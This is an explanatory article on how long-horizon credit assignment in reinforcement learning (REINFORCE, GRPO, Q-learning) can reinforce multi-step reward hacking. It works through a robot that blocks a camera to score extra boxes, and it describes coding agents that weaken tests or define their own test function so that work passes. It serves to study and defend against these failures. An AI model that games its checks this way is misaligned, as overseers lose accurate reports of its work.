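# How long-horizon credit assignment makes setup-then-exploit strategies learnable

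## Reward, return and strategies that set up an exploit

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a training system scores the result with a number called the reward, and an update makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Often the score arrives long after the action that earned it. A chess program may win at move 60 because of a sacrifice at move 20, but the final result doesn't identify that move as the cause. Credit assignment means working out how much each action contributed to the reward that followed. It is called long-horizon when many steps separate the action from the reward.

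Long-horizon credit assignment lets a program learn to prepare, by taking actions that bring no reward now but lead to more later. Designers usually want this, but the reward is only a measure of what they want, and a program can also prepare to defeat that measure. It may learn to disable a sensor, or to write an easy test for its own later work, because the later work then scores higher than honest work would. An early action that brings little or no reward itself but makes a later exploit possible is called a setup action, and the whole plan is called a setup-then-exploit strategy.

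### Agents, episodes and measured reward

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) formalises this setup as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a function that assigns a reward to each pair of state and action, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a number that sets how much a delayed reward counts. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

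The scheme fits very different systems. For a robot on a grid, the state is the position of everything on the grid and an action is a move. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, applies it to models that use tools over many turns. In that setting, an action is the model's whole response in one turn, and the state includes the conversation so far and an environment the model only partly observes.

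Measured reward is the number that the training system computes and optimizes. The intended outcome is what the designer wanted that number to represent. Pignatelli and colleagues adopt the "reward hypothesis" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. That may be doubtful for people, but it is true of the training system by construction, because its calculations use no other description of the goal.

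### The two-box example

A robot's task is to drop one box down a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling down the hole. The measured reward is 1 for each box that goes down. In the first state, the robot can either "deliver" or "block the camera". "Deliver" drops a box in view of the camera, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. "Block the camera" gives 0 and leads to four more steps. At each of these, the robot can continue or stop, and stopping ends the episode with no further reward. Continuing gives rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1 at the four steps, in that order.

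| Step | Action in the exploit | What happens | Measured reward | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block the camera | The camera no longer has a view of the hole | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Continue | The robot moves the first box to the hole | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Continue | The first box falls | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Continue | The robot moves the second box to the hole | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Continue | The second box falls | 1 | 2 |

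The honest episode lasts one step and earns 1. The exploit lasts five steps and earns 2.

The two-box example simplifies a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes training each step without the rewards that come after it. An earlier version of the idea appears in *A toy model of the control problem* (Armstrong, 2015), where a robot pushes blocks into a hole that can hold any number of them and receives a tiny penalty for every step. *DQN agent in toy control problem*, a later implementation with a learning agent, describes Armstrong's world as a five-by-seven grid with six movable blocks and a camera that checks that only one block goes in. The two-box example leaves out the geometry, so a single action puts a box in front of the camera, whereas a robot on a grid has to find the moves that get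 it there.

### Return, value and advantage

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. The return from step 1 of the exploit is 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The return from step 4 is 0 + 1 = 1, which leaves out the reward at step 3 because no action at step 4 could have caused it.

Many training systems count late rewards for less than early ones. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the return Gₜ from that step is

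Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce a reward's value. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts as 0.81 and a reward four steps away as about 0.66, so blocking the camera and carrying on returns about 1.47. Honest delivery is rewarded immediately, so it still returns 1. The other figures for the two-box example leave discounting out.

A return is measured over one episode, whereas a value function estimates the average return under a given policy. The value of a state, v(s), is the expected return from that state onward. The value of an action, q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The advantage of an action, q(s, a) − v(s), is how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state. Pignatelli and colleagues list the advantage among the common stand-ins for credit in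 reinforcement learning. Many methods make an action more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

Suppose the robot picks at random, with even odds at every choice. It is easiest to work from the end:

- At step 5 the robot continues half the time and earns 1, so that state has a value of 0.5.
- At step 4 continuing pays nothing but leads to step 5 half the time, which gives 0.25.
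- At step 3 the value is half of 1 + 0.25, or 0.625.
- At step 2 it is half of that again, or about 0.31.

Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward and leads to step 2, so its value is also about 0.31. Delivery has a value of 1. The value of the first state is the average of the two, about 0.66, so the advantage of blocking is about −0.34. For an untrained robot, blocking the camera has a lower expected return than delivering, even though the exploit it sets up has the highest return in the problem.

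That changes as the robot learns the later steps. If it continues with probability p at each of them, blocking is worth p² + p⁴, which exceeds 1 once p is above about 0.79. At p = 0.9 the value is about 1.47, the same as with a discount factor of 0.9, because a 10% chance of stopping at each step reduces expected later reward just as the discount does. The advantage of a setup action depends on how well the agent already carries out the rest of the plan. A robot that settles on delivery early may never discover that blocking can yield more reward, because it rarely reaches the states where it could learn to continue.

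### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Reward hacking means getting high measured reward in a way that the designer would reject if they understood it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) covers much the same behavior, which it describes as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, a student who is rewarded for good homework copies someone else's.

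Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimizes an imperfect proxy reward and, as a result, performs poorly on the true reward, which expresses what the designer cares about. They call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return.

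The two-box reward fails that test. For their gridworld, Farquhar and colleagues defined an ideal reward, hidden from the agent, of +1 for the first box and −1 for each further box. A robot that switches from delivery to the exploit raises its measured return from 1 to 2 but lowers its return under the ideal reward from 1 to 0.

Farquhar and colleagues then divide reward hacking by the number of steps it takes. In single-step reward hacking, a policy takes an undesired action and receives a high reward for it. In multi-step reward hacking, a policy follows an undesired strategy over several steps and achieves a high return, and at least two of the steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that return. The two-box exploit is multi-step because the robot needs both the block and the later deliveries to get a return of 2. Blocking the camera earns no reward by itself, but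 without the block, the episode ends when the first box falls, so the robot can't be rewarded for a second.

Whether an exploit takes one step or several depends on what counts as a step. For Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment on which it could base its next action. A language model that writes a long program in one turn therefore takes a single step, however many tricks the program contains. One of their coding tasks allows both kinds of hack. A model first writes tests for a programming problem and then, in a second turn, writes a program that has to pass them. It can cheat in the second turn alone by writing a program that lists the expected answers, which is a single-action exploit. It can also write tests so easy that a nearly empty program passes, which requires both turns.

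Farquhar and colleagues expect exploits that span several steps to be harder to detect, because there are more sequences of actions than single actions and because an early action can spoil the evaluation of later ones, as blocking the camera does. They concede that their preference for facing single-step hacks is pragmatic and relies on designers choosing steps small enough to evaluate accurately.

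### The credit assignment problem

When the robot completes the exploit, it receives reward at steps 3 and 5. The action at step 1 made both rewards possible, but its own reward was 0, so a learning rule that used only each action's immediate reward would not reinforce it.

Pignatelli and colleagues trace the general credit assignment problem to Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 described it as distributing the credit for a success among the many decisions that went into it. Sutton's 1984 dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the problem of assigning credit across time. The word "temporal" distinguishes this from the related problems of deciding which parameters of a neural network or which of several agents deserve credit.

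Picking good actions and assigning credit are related tasks, but an action can be optimal without contributing to the outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem in which the agent chooses between two actions at every step, but the first choice alone decides whether it reaches the reward. After the right first choice, every later action is optimal because none can change the result, and for the same reason none contributes to it. Credit in their sense measures an action's influence on an outcome, so it depends on how necessary the action was as well as whether it belonged to a successful episode.

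In the two-box exploit, by contrast, every action matters, though by different amounts. Stopping at step 2 or 3 loses both points, and stopping at step 4 or 5 loses one. These differences are not visible in a record of a single successful exploit, which contains only five actions and a total of 2. The record would look the same if blocking the camera had been unnecessary. Identifying the actions that mattered requires a comparison with other episodes or a good estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

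The comparison gets harder as episodes grow. According to Zhang, episodes for language-model agents typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns, often with a single reward at the end for success or failure. In one reported setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). If training gives every turn an equal share of the final result, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same blame as dozens of correct turns after it. Likewise, a setup action receives the same credit as every other turn.

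### Three conditions for learning the strategy

An agent can learn a setup-then-exploit strategy from reward only if the episode is long enough to include both the setup and the exploit, the agent tries the strategy during exploration, and the update credits the setup for the later reward.

Episode length limits how much reward an exploit can earn. If the two-box episode ended after two steps, blocking the camera could not earn any reward. With three or four steps, it could earn 1, which only ties with delivery. The exploit earns more than delivery only if the episode lasts at least five steps.

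Exploration means trying actions that the agent's policy does not yet favour. Reinforcement acts on behaviour that has occurred, so the agent has to stumble on the exploit before training can strengthen it. A robot that chooses at random completes all five steps once in 32 episodes on average. If the exploit took two more choices, the robot would complete it once in 128. Partial success helps because blocking and then continuing twice already earns a point, and that happens once in eight episodes.

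Whether training reinforces the setup depends on which rewards the update credits to it. If the update at step 1 counts only the reward at step 1, blocking scores 0 and delivery scores 1, so training discourages blocking no matter how often the robot completes the exploit. If the update counts all rewards up to step 5, a completed exploit scores 2, more than delivery. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent can still learn a setup action without credit for later rewards if the action itself happens to earn a high reward. The agent can then discover, over a shorter span of steps, that the action makes an exploit possible. They consider this far less dangerous than a training process that optimizes for the whole plan.

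Exploration and credit assignment need different remedies. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish between guiding an agent away from reward hacks, so that it seldom tries them, and changing the incentives, so that training does not reinforce the hacks it does try. A designer who relies only on guiding the agent has no protection once it finds an exploit by chance.

Even when all three conditions appear to hold, agents may fail to learn a setup-then-exploit strategy if training is unstable. Farquhar and colleagues report an inconclusive experiment in which two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each earned the difference between its private limit and the price it paid, and each had the higher limit in half of the auctions, so both would have gained by taking turns to win at a very low price. Some agents coordinated by stating their limits openly, and others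 by encoding them in the size of the opening bid. Their rewards jumped, but they always drifted back to bidding up to their limits. Farquhar and colleagues suspect the learning setup, in which two agents were changing at once and episodes were much longer than in their other language-model tasks.

### One calculation for preparation and for exploits

The numbers in the two-box example could also describe a plan the designer wants. In this version, the designer wants both boxes down the hole, there is no camera, and the first action is "fetch a trolley" instead of "block the camera". Fetching the trolley gives a reward of 0, and the next four steps give 0, 1, 0 and 1. The alternative is still to drop one box by hand for a reward of 1. Every return, value and advantage is the same as before, so every update is too, and a robot would learn at the same rate in either world.

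The two problems differ only in what the designer thinks of the result, which isn't part of the calculation. The update depends only on measured reward, so a method that gets better at tracing reward back to the trolley gets equally better at tracing it back to the blocked camera. To separate the two, the designer has to change something that is part of the calculation. For example, a penalty of more than 1 for blocking the camera would bring the exploit's return below that of honest delivery, but a designer can only penalize a setup action that they have recognized as one.

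Even experts can find it hard to tell whether a strange action is a good one. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move at first looked like a blunder to top players, but after the game they judged it brilliant. Go has an exact definition of winning, so a high return is good evidence that a strange move was strong. When the measured reward can differ from the intended outcome, a strange early action followed by a high return may be a good new strategy, or it may have led to a state in which the reward no longer measures what it should.

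## Crediting an early action with the return of the whole episode

The simplest way to credit an early action for a late reward is to wait until the episode ends and score the action by the total reward that followed it. This method, called Monte Carlo credit, relies on complete sampled episodes, whereas bootstrapping updates one estimate from another before the outcome is known.

### From expected return to an update rule

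A policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and produces each possible episode τ with some probability P(τ). If R(τ) is the total reward in that episode, the expected return is

J(θ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ),

summed over all possible episodes. Training should move θ in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. A change in θ alters how likely each episode is but not how much it earns, so ∇J = Σ ∇P(τ) R(τ). No training system can list every episode, but it can sample some. Because ∇P = P ∇log P, the sum becomes an average over samples:

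∇J = E[R(τ) ∇log P(τ)].

The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for the states. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on θ. This leaves

∇J = E[R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

Each ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the change in the parameters that makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. The rule is therefore to run an episode and make every action in it more likely in proportion to the total reward.

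This rule is REINFORCE, introduced in Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Williams proved that its average update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward, including when the only reward comes at the end of a many-step episode. The learner keeps one running total per parameter, adds to it at every step, and multiplies it by the reward at the end, without recording how long ago the agent took each action.

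*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the terms pairing an action with earlier rewards average to zero, so dropping them reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. The update then weights each action's gradient term only by Gₜ, the return that followed the action.

In the two-box example, the returns at the five steps of a completed exploit are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. A single episode therefore credits "block" with 2, as much as the step at which the first box falls. Suppose one parameter x sets the probability of blocking, b = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Then ∇log π is 1 − b for blocking and −b for delivering. When b = 0.5, one completed exploit raises x by 2 × 0.5 = 1 and one honest delivery lowers it by 0.5, both multiplied by the learning rate, so it takes two deliveries to cancel one exploit.

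### Why blocking becomes less likely at first

An untrained robot rarely completes the exploit. Of every 16 episodes in which it blocks the camera, on average 12 return 0, three return 1 and one returns 2. REINFORCE credits blocking with 2 when the exploit works, but it also credits blocking with the lower returns of the other 15 episodes, so at first it favours delivery.

The value of blocking, given earlier as p² + p⁴, is the chance of earning the first point plus the chance of earning the second, where p is the chance of continuing at each later step. This value equals 1 when p² = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, so the threshold is p ≈ 0.786.

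| Chance of continuing at each step | Chance of completing the exploit after blocking | Average return from blocking | Average return from delivering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.31 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.786 | 38% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 1.47 | 1 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.00 | 1 |

The setup can be worthwhile even if the robot is unreliable. At the threshold, it completes the exploit in only 38% of attempts and gets no reward in another 38%.

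Below the threshold, the updates make blocking less likely. They also make continuing more likely, because a robot that has already blocked the camera earns more by continuing than by stopping. The outcome depends on which change happens faster. Suppose each choice has its own parameter, all choices start at even odds, and training follows the exact expected gradient in small steps. The probability of blocking then falls from 50% to about 8%. By that point, the probability of continuing is 84% at steps 2 and 3 and 65% at steps 4 and 5, so blocking is worth 1 and its probability begins to rise. The robot ends up with the exploit, although someone who stopped watching during the decline would conclude that training had removed it.

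A real run has a limited number of episodes, and bad luck during the decline can make blocking so rare that the robot effectively stops trying it. Williams describes this danger in a simpler problem, a single choice between two actions. The average update there always makes the better action more likely, yet the learner can still settle permanently on the worse one. The risk is greater for the two-box robot because its average update at first makes delivery more likely.

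The later steps may also need little practice if the agent can already do them. Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The correct decisions in the data depended on nationality, so the model could score higher by hinting at it in the rewrite. To find out how much the two steps relied on each other, the researchers also gave the rewritten applications to a frozen model that had received none of this training. Early on, the trained model had only a small advantage over the frozen one, which suggests that it had learned to slant its rewrites in ways the frozen model already responded to. The advantage grew later, as the two steps adapted to each other. In the two-box example's terms, p was high from the start, so the setup increased the reward immediately.

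Farquhar and colleagues also trained a neural network on their camera gridworld with PPO, a popular policy-gradient method. On average across ten runs, the agent learned to block the camera. This shows a policy gradient reinforcing a setup that earns no reward itself, though it isn't a pure test of Monte Carlo credit because PPO combines sampled returns with a learned value function.

### Noise from the other steps

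The return after a setup action also includes the effects of everything else that happened. Suppose T other steps each add an independent random amount with variance σ² to the return. Their combined variance is Tσ². Let Δ be the average difference that the setup makes. If the learner compares n episodes that contain the setup with n that don't, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2Tσ²/n). For Δ to be twice as large as this error, the learner needs

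n = 8Tσ²/Δ².

The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the length of the episode and quadruples when the setup's effect halves. At p = 0.9, blocking is worth 0.47 more than delivering. If the task also contained ten irrelevant steps, each with a variance of 0.25, their noise alone would require about 90 episodes of each kind, and 100 such steps would require about 920.

A single pass-or-fail reward has a variance of at most 0.25, however long the episode, but length still adds noise through the network's shared parameters. The update for one episode is a sum of T terms, one per action, all multiplied by the same result, and only one of them concerns the setup. Zhang estimates that the variance of the whole update is proportional to T times the variance of the reward, and that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. This is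 an order-of-magnitude estimate, because real turns are not independent or equally important. Zhang links the noise to the "echo trap", a failure reported in 2025 in which agents trained on whole-episode credit fall into repetitive behaviour.

Episodes have become much longer. In Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, a model's answer takes about 500 tokens for a simple maths problem and can take more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem. Agents that use tools routinely produce 100,000 to 500,000 tokens per episode. Williams had already found the episodic form of REINFORCE "especially slow" on the small networks of 1992, and attributed this to its spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times.

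### Baselines

A baseline is a number subtracted from the return before the update. It doesn't change the expected gradient as long as it doesn't depend on the action. For a baseline B, the subtracted term averages to

B Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = B Σ ∇π(a|s) = B ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1. A common choice, according to the textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is the value of the state. The multiplier is then a sampled version of the advantage.

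For the untrained two-box robot, the value of the first state is about 0.66. With that value as the baseline, a completed exploit weights the update to "block" by +1.34, a delivery weights the update to "deliver" by +0.34, and a blocked episode that earns nothing weights the update to "block" by −0.66. Without a baseline, the failed attempt would cause no update, and every delivery would strengthen "deliver" just because its reward is positive. Williams discusses a learner with two actions that both earn fixed positive rewards. Without a baseline, it drifts like a biased random walk and can end up on the worse action, but if the baseline lies between the two rewards, every update moves it towards the better one.

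A baseline at step 1 can remove only the variation that is predictable at step 1, so the randomness from later steps remains and grows with episode length. Discounting reduces that randomness, but *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) points out that it also biases the gradient. This bias reduces the credit a setup action gets, because all of its reward comes late.

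### Group-relative training of language models

For a large language model, estimating values usually means training a second model of similar size. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, to avoid this. The training system samples a group of attempts at the same task and uses their average reward as the baseline. Attempt i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

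The original GRPO experiments sampled 64 answers to each maths question and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. Researchers now use GRPO on far longer episodes, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that it is rapidly becoming the standard for training agents.

Basic GRPO calculates one advantage per episode and applies it to every token the model wrote. *DRACO* (2026) describes the advantage as a multiplier on each token's gradient, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely in its context and a negative one makes it less likely. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes the same use of a single advantage for agents that work over many turns with a pass-or-fail reward. The update skips text from the environment, such as search results, because the model didn't write it.

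Suppose a coding agent weakens a test at turn 5, reads an irrelevant file at turn 20, and submits a program at turn 60 that passes only because of the weakened test. If the episode scores above its group's average, GRPO makes all three actions more likely, using the episode's advantage as the multiplier for each. It can distinguish the irrelevant action from the useful ones only by comparing many episodes. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if every attempt includes reading the file, the increases and decreases roughly cancel. Weakening the test appears mainly in high-scoring attempts, so its updates accumulate. But if only the winning attempt happens to read the file, the update reinforces reading the file along with weakening the test, and updates from later groups have to correct the mistake. Several refinements of GRPO give different turns different credit.

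### One better episode in a group of 16

Suppose 15 of 16 attempts earn the same reward and one earns m more. The group mean is then m/16 above the shared reward, and the best attempt is 15m/16 above the mean. The standard deviation is √15 × m/16. Dividing each attempt's distance from the mean by the standard deviation cancels m, so the best attempt has an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, and each of the others has about −0.26.

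If 15 two-box robots deliver honestly and one completes the exploit, blocking the camera gets a credit of +3.87. The credit would be the same if the exploit earned 1.01 instead of 2, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the exploit's margin over honest delivery. In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the size of the margin noticeably affects the credit only when the margin is also tiny.

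Standardizing also magnifies failures. If only one robot blocks the camera, and it then stops and earns nothing, its advantage is −3.87. If it earns 1, like the others, every advantage is zero. The average advantage of a lone attempt to block is therefore 3.87 × [p⁴ − (1 − p²)], which is negative until p² + p⁴ exceeds 1, at the same threshold as before, p = 0.786.

The match depends on the exploit gaining as much when it works as it loses when it fails. An exploit that gains 0.01 nine times in ten and loses 1 otherwise lowers the expected return by about 0.09. But a lone attempt in a group of 16 still gets an average push of 3.87 × (0.9 − 0.1), or about +3.1. Standardized advantages can therefore reinforce a strategy that lowers even the measured reward, if its small gains are frequent and its large losses are rare.

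*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar magnification in training runs. Language-model agents did household tasks in a text game, with a large reward for success and a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the extra reward was the main source of differences between attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarged those differences. Making the extra reward ten times smaller left the size of the advantages almost unchanged. The agents ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of agents trained without the extra reward. This is strong evidence that the division caused the failure, although the exploit was making observations predictable, and Wang did not test a separate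 setup action.

Several versions of GRPO don't divide by the group's standard deviation. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts only the group mean, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the missing division as what distinguishes Dr. GRPO. Without it, the best of 16 attempts has an advantage of 15m/16, where m is its margin over the others. The two-box exploit gets 0.94, and an exploit that earned 1.01 would get about 0.01. A small margin has a small effect, but every token in the episode still shares the same advantage.

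### Rewards capped at pass or fail

Many language-model tasks give a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, so an exploit can earn more than honest attempts only where some honest attempts fail. If the two-box reward were 1 for getting at least one box down the hole, a completed exploit would earn no more than a delivery. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes that when every attempt in a group passes, the rewards have no variance and GRPO gets no useful advantage from them.

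An undetected hack gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts in its group pass. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives this advantage for a group of 16. It is 3.75 if no other attempt passes, 1.68 if four attempts pass in all, 0.97 if eight pass, and 0.25 if 15 pass. (The first figure is 3.75 instead of 3.87 because the paper uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on tasks that the agent can rarely do honestly.

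Li and colleagues used this result to decide where to look for hacks. In one of their environments, a model solved programming problems but could also pass by defining its own test function, which the grader then ran. About a quarter of attempts were hacks at the start. The researchers could check only a third of the passing attempts with a stricter test, and they penalized each hack they caught. When they checked the groups with the fewest passes first, hacking fell to nearly zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. With groups checked in random order, under the same penalty and limit on checks, 36% to 52% of attempts were still hacks late in training.

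These hacks fit into a single response, so the experiment tests how GRPO compares attempts, not how it credits actions across turns. The comparison works the same way for a longer exploit, because basic GRPO uses only the total reward of each episode. If a setup at turn 5 produces the only pass in a group of 16, it gets the same advantage as a single-turn hack would.

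## Passing value backward with temporal-difference learning

Monte Carlo methods assign credit only at the end of the episode. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates an estimate after every step by comparing it with the estimate one step later. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, TD learning raises the forecast for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday's weather. Sutton traces the method to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which used its evaluation of one position to correct its evaluation of the position before.

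In this way, a reward can reach a much earlier action through a series of one-step updates, none of which spans the whole delay.

### The temporal-difference error and Q-learning

Let V(s) be the current estimate of the value of state s. When the agent moves from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁ and receives reward rₜ, the temporal-difference error is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

The error δₜ is positive when the step went better than V(sₜ) predicted. TD learning adds αδₜ to V(sₜ), where α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. This is called bootstrapping because the update uses the estimate V(sₜ₊₁) in place of all the rewards still to come.

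Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, in a Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state and updates it after every step:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α[rₜ + γ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)].

The maximum is the value of the best known action in the next state, whether or not the agent takes that action. If the episode ends, the maximum is 0. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that these estimates converge to the values of the best possible policy. Their proof requires a table with a separate entry for each state and action, an agent that keeps trying every action in every state, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace.

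### Replaying the two-box exploit

Suppose the robot completes the two-box exploit once, and the training system replays the record several times from step 1 to step 5. All estimates start at 0, there is no discount, and the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate.

| Pass | Block (step 1) | Continue (step 2) | Continue (step 3) | Continue (step 4) | Continue (step 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
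| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first pass changes the value estimates only for the two steps that earn a reward. Each later pass moves credit for those rewards back one step, so "block" gets credit for the first box on pass 3 and for the second box on pass 5. Honest delivery is worth 1, so blocking ties with it on pass 3 and overtakes it on pass 5. A single Monte Carlo update would credit "block" with 2.

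After n passes, the value of "block" equals the most the robot could earn in n steps. Value iteration follows the same pattern, but it updates every state and action at once using the known rules of the environment. Farquhar and colleagues used it for their main camera experiment. The agent learned to block the camera when the calculation covered enough future steps, without having to find the exploit by chance.

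Replaying the episode in reverse removes the delay. Step 5 gets a value of 1, then step 4 gets 1 from step 5, step 3 gets 1 + 1 = 2, and steps 2 and 1 each get 2. One pass is enough because each update uses a value the training system has just corrected. But as Sutton points out, working backward means waiting until the episode ends, which gives up the advantage of learning during it.

Learning in a single reverse pass also depends on the learning rate of 1. At a rate of 0.1, each update closes only a tenth of the gap between an estimate and its target. If delivery already has its correct value of 1, blocking's estimate overtakes it after seven Monte Carlo updates, 33 reverse passes or 36 forward passes. Reversing the order saves only three passes because value must build up gradually at every step between the reward and the setup.

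### Reinforcing the setup before the exploit occurs

After pass 4, the best action in the state "camera blocked" is worth 2, but "block" is still worth only 1. The next time the robot blocks the camera, Q-learning raises the value of "block" to 2 before the robot has moved a box to the hole. The update would be the same if the robot then stopped and earned nothing.

One-step TD learning depends less on luck than Monte Carlo learning does. Suppose the robot continues with probability 0.9 at each step, and V, the estimated value, is correct at 1.47 for the state "camera blocked". One-step TD learning then credits blocking with 1.47 on every attempt. The Monte Carlo credit is 0 in 19% of attempts, 1 in 15% and 2 in 66%. Its average is also 1.47, but it takes many attempts to estimate that average reliably.

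Sutton makes the same point with a board game. A player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves to a position that usually loses, and then wins anyway. Monte Carlo learning would rate the unfamiliar position as a win. TD learning would rate it as poor, which is the better guess because the win came from luck later in the game. In the same way, TD learning can assign a high value to a new setup action that leads to a state the agent already knows how to exploit.

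Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) show in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the TD error is equivalent to a modified reward that includes a bonus for moving to a state with a higher estimated value. Blocking the camera has a measured reward of 0, but once the value estimate reflects the exploit, the update reinforces blocking as if it had earned a positive reward. A designer who looks for reward hacking only in high-scoring episodes would miss some of the updates that strengthen the setup.

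Q-learning also avoids the Monte Carlo threshold, which required the robot to have about a 79% chance of continuing at each step. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, so the robot's habit of stopping doesn't lower the value of blocking. Once the robot has tried each step and the values have been passed back, "block" is worth 2 even if the robot continues only half the time. TD methods that estimate the value of the robot's current policy still have the threshold, because their estimates include the chance that it will stop.

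### Joining fragments of different episodes

Bootstrapping can also connect a setup in one episode with an exploit in another, even when no episode contains both. Suppose that in one episode the robot blocks the camera, stops and earns 0. Another episode happens to start with a box in front of the camera, and the robot continues four times and earns 2.

Replaying the second episode in reverse gives the state "camera blocked" a value of 2. When Q-learning then replays the first episode, it credits "block" with 0 + 2 = 2. A Monte Carlo update credits "block" with 0, because the only episode in which the robot blocked the camera had a return of 0.

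A coding agent could similarly learn that tests are easy to pass in repositories where they are already weak. If it then weakened a test itself but failed to finish the task, bootstrapping could still credit that change for leading to a state the agent already values highly.

This requires three things:

- **Shared states.** Both episodes must pass through the same state, or through states that the value function treats as similar.
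- **Off-policy data.** The training system must be able to learn from actions that its current policy would not choose. Watkins and Dayan note that Q-learning's individual transitions need not come from one continuous sequence.
- **An accurate value estimate.** Credit for the setup can be no better than the estimate for the state where the fragments meet.

If every two-box episode began at step 1 with a clear camera, joining fragments would add little. The robot could reach the later steps only by blocking the camera first, so any episode that earned 2 would contain the whole exploit. Joining fragments matters when the exploitable state can be reached in several ways, such as through different starting conditions, accidents or alternative setup actions.

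In large environments, two episodes rarely pass through exactly the same state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues tested how much joining, which they call stitching, depends on TD learning when a neural network estimates the values (*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, 2025). Their agents moved boxes around small grids, but even three boxes on a four-by-four grid have 560 possible arrangements, and eight on a five-by-five grid have more than a million.

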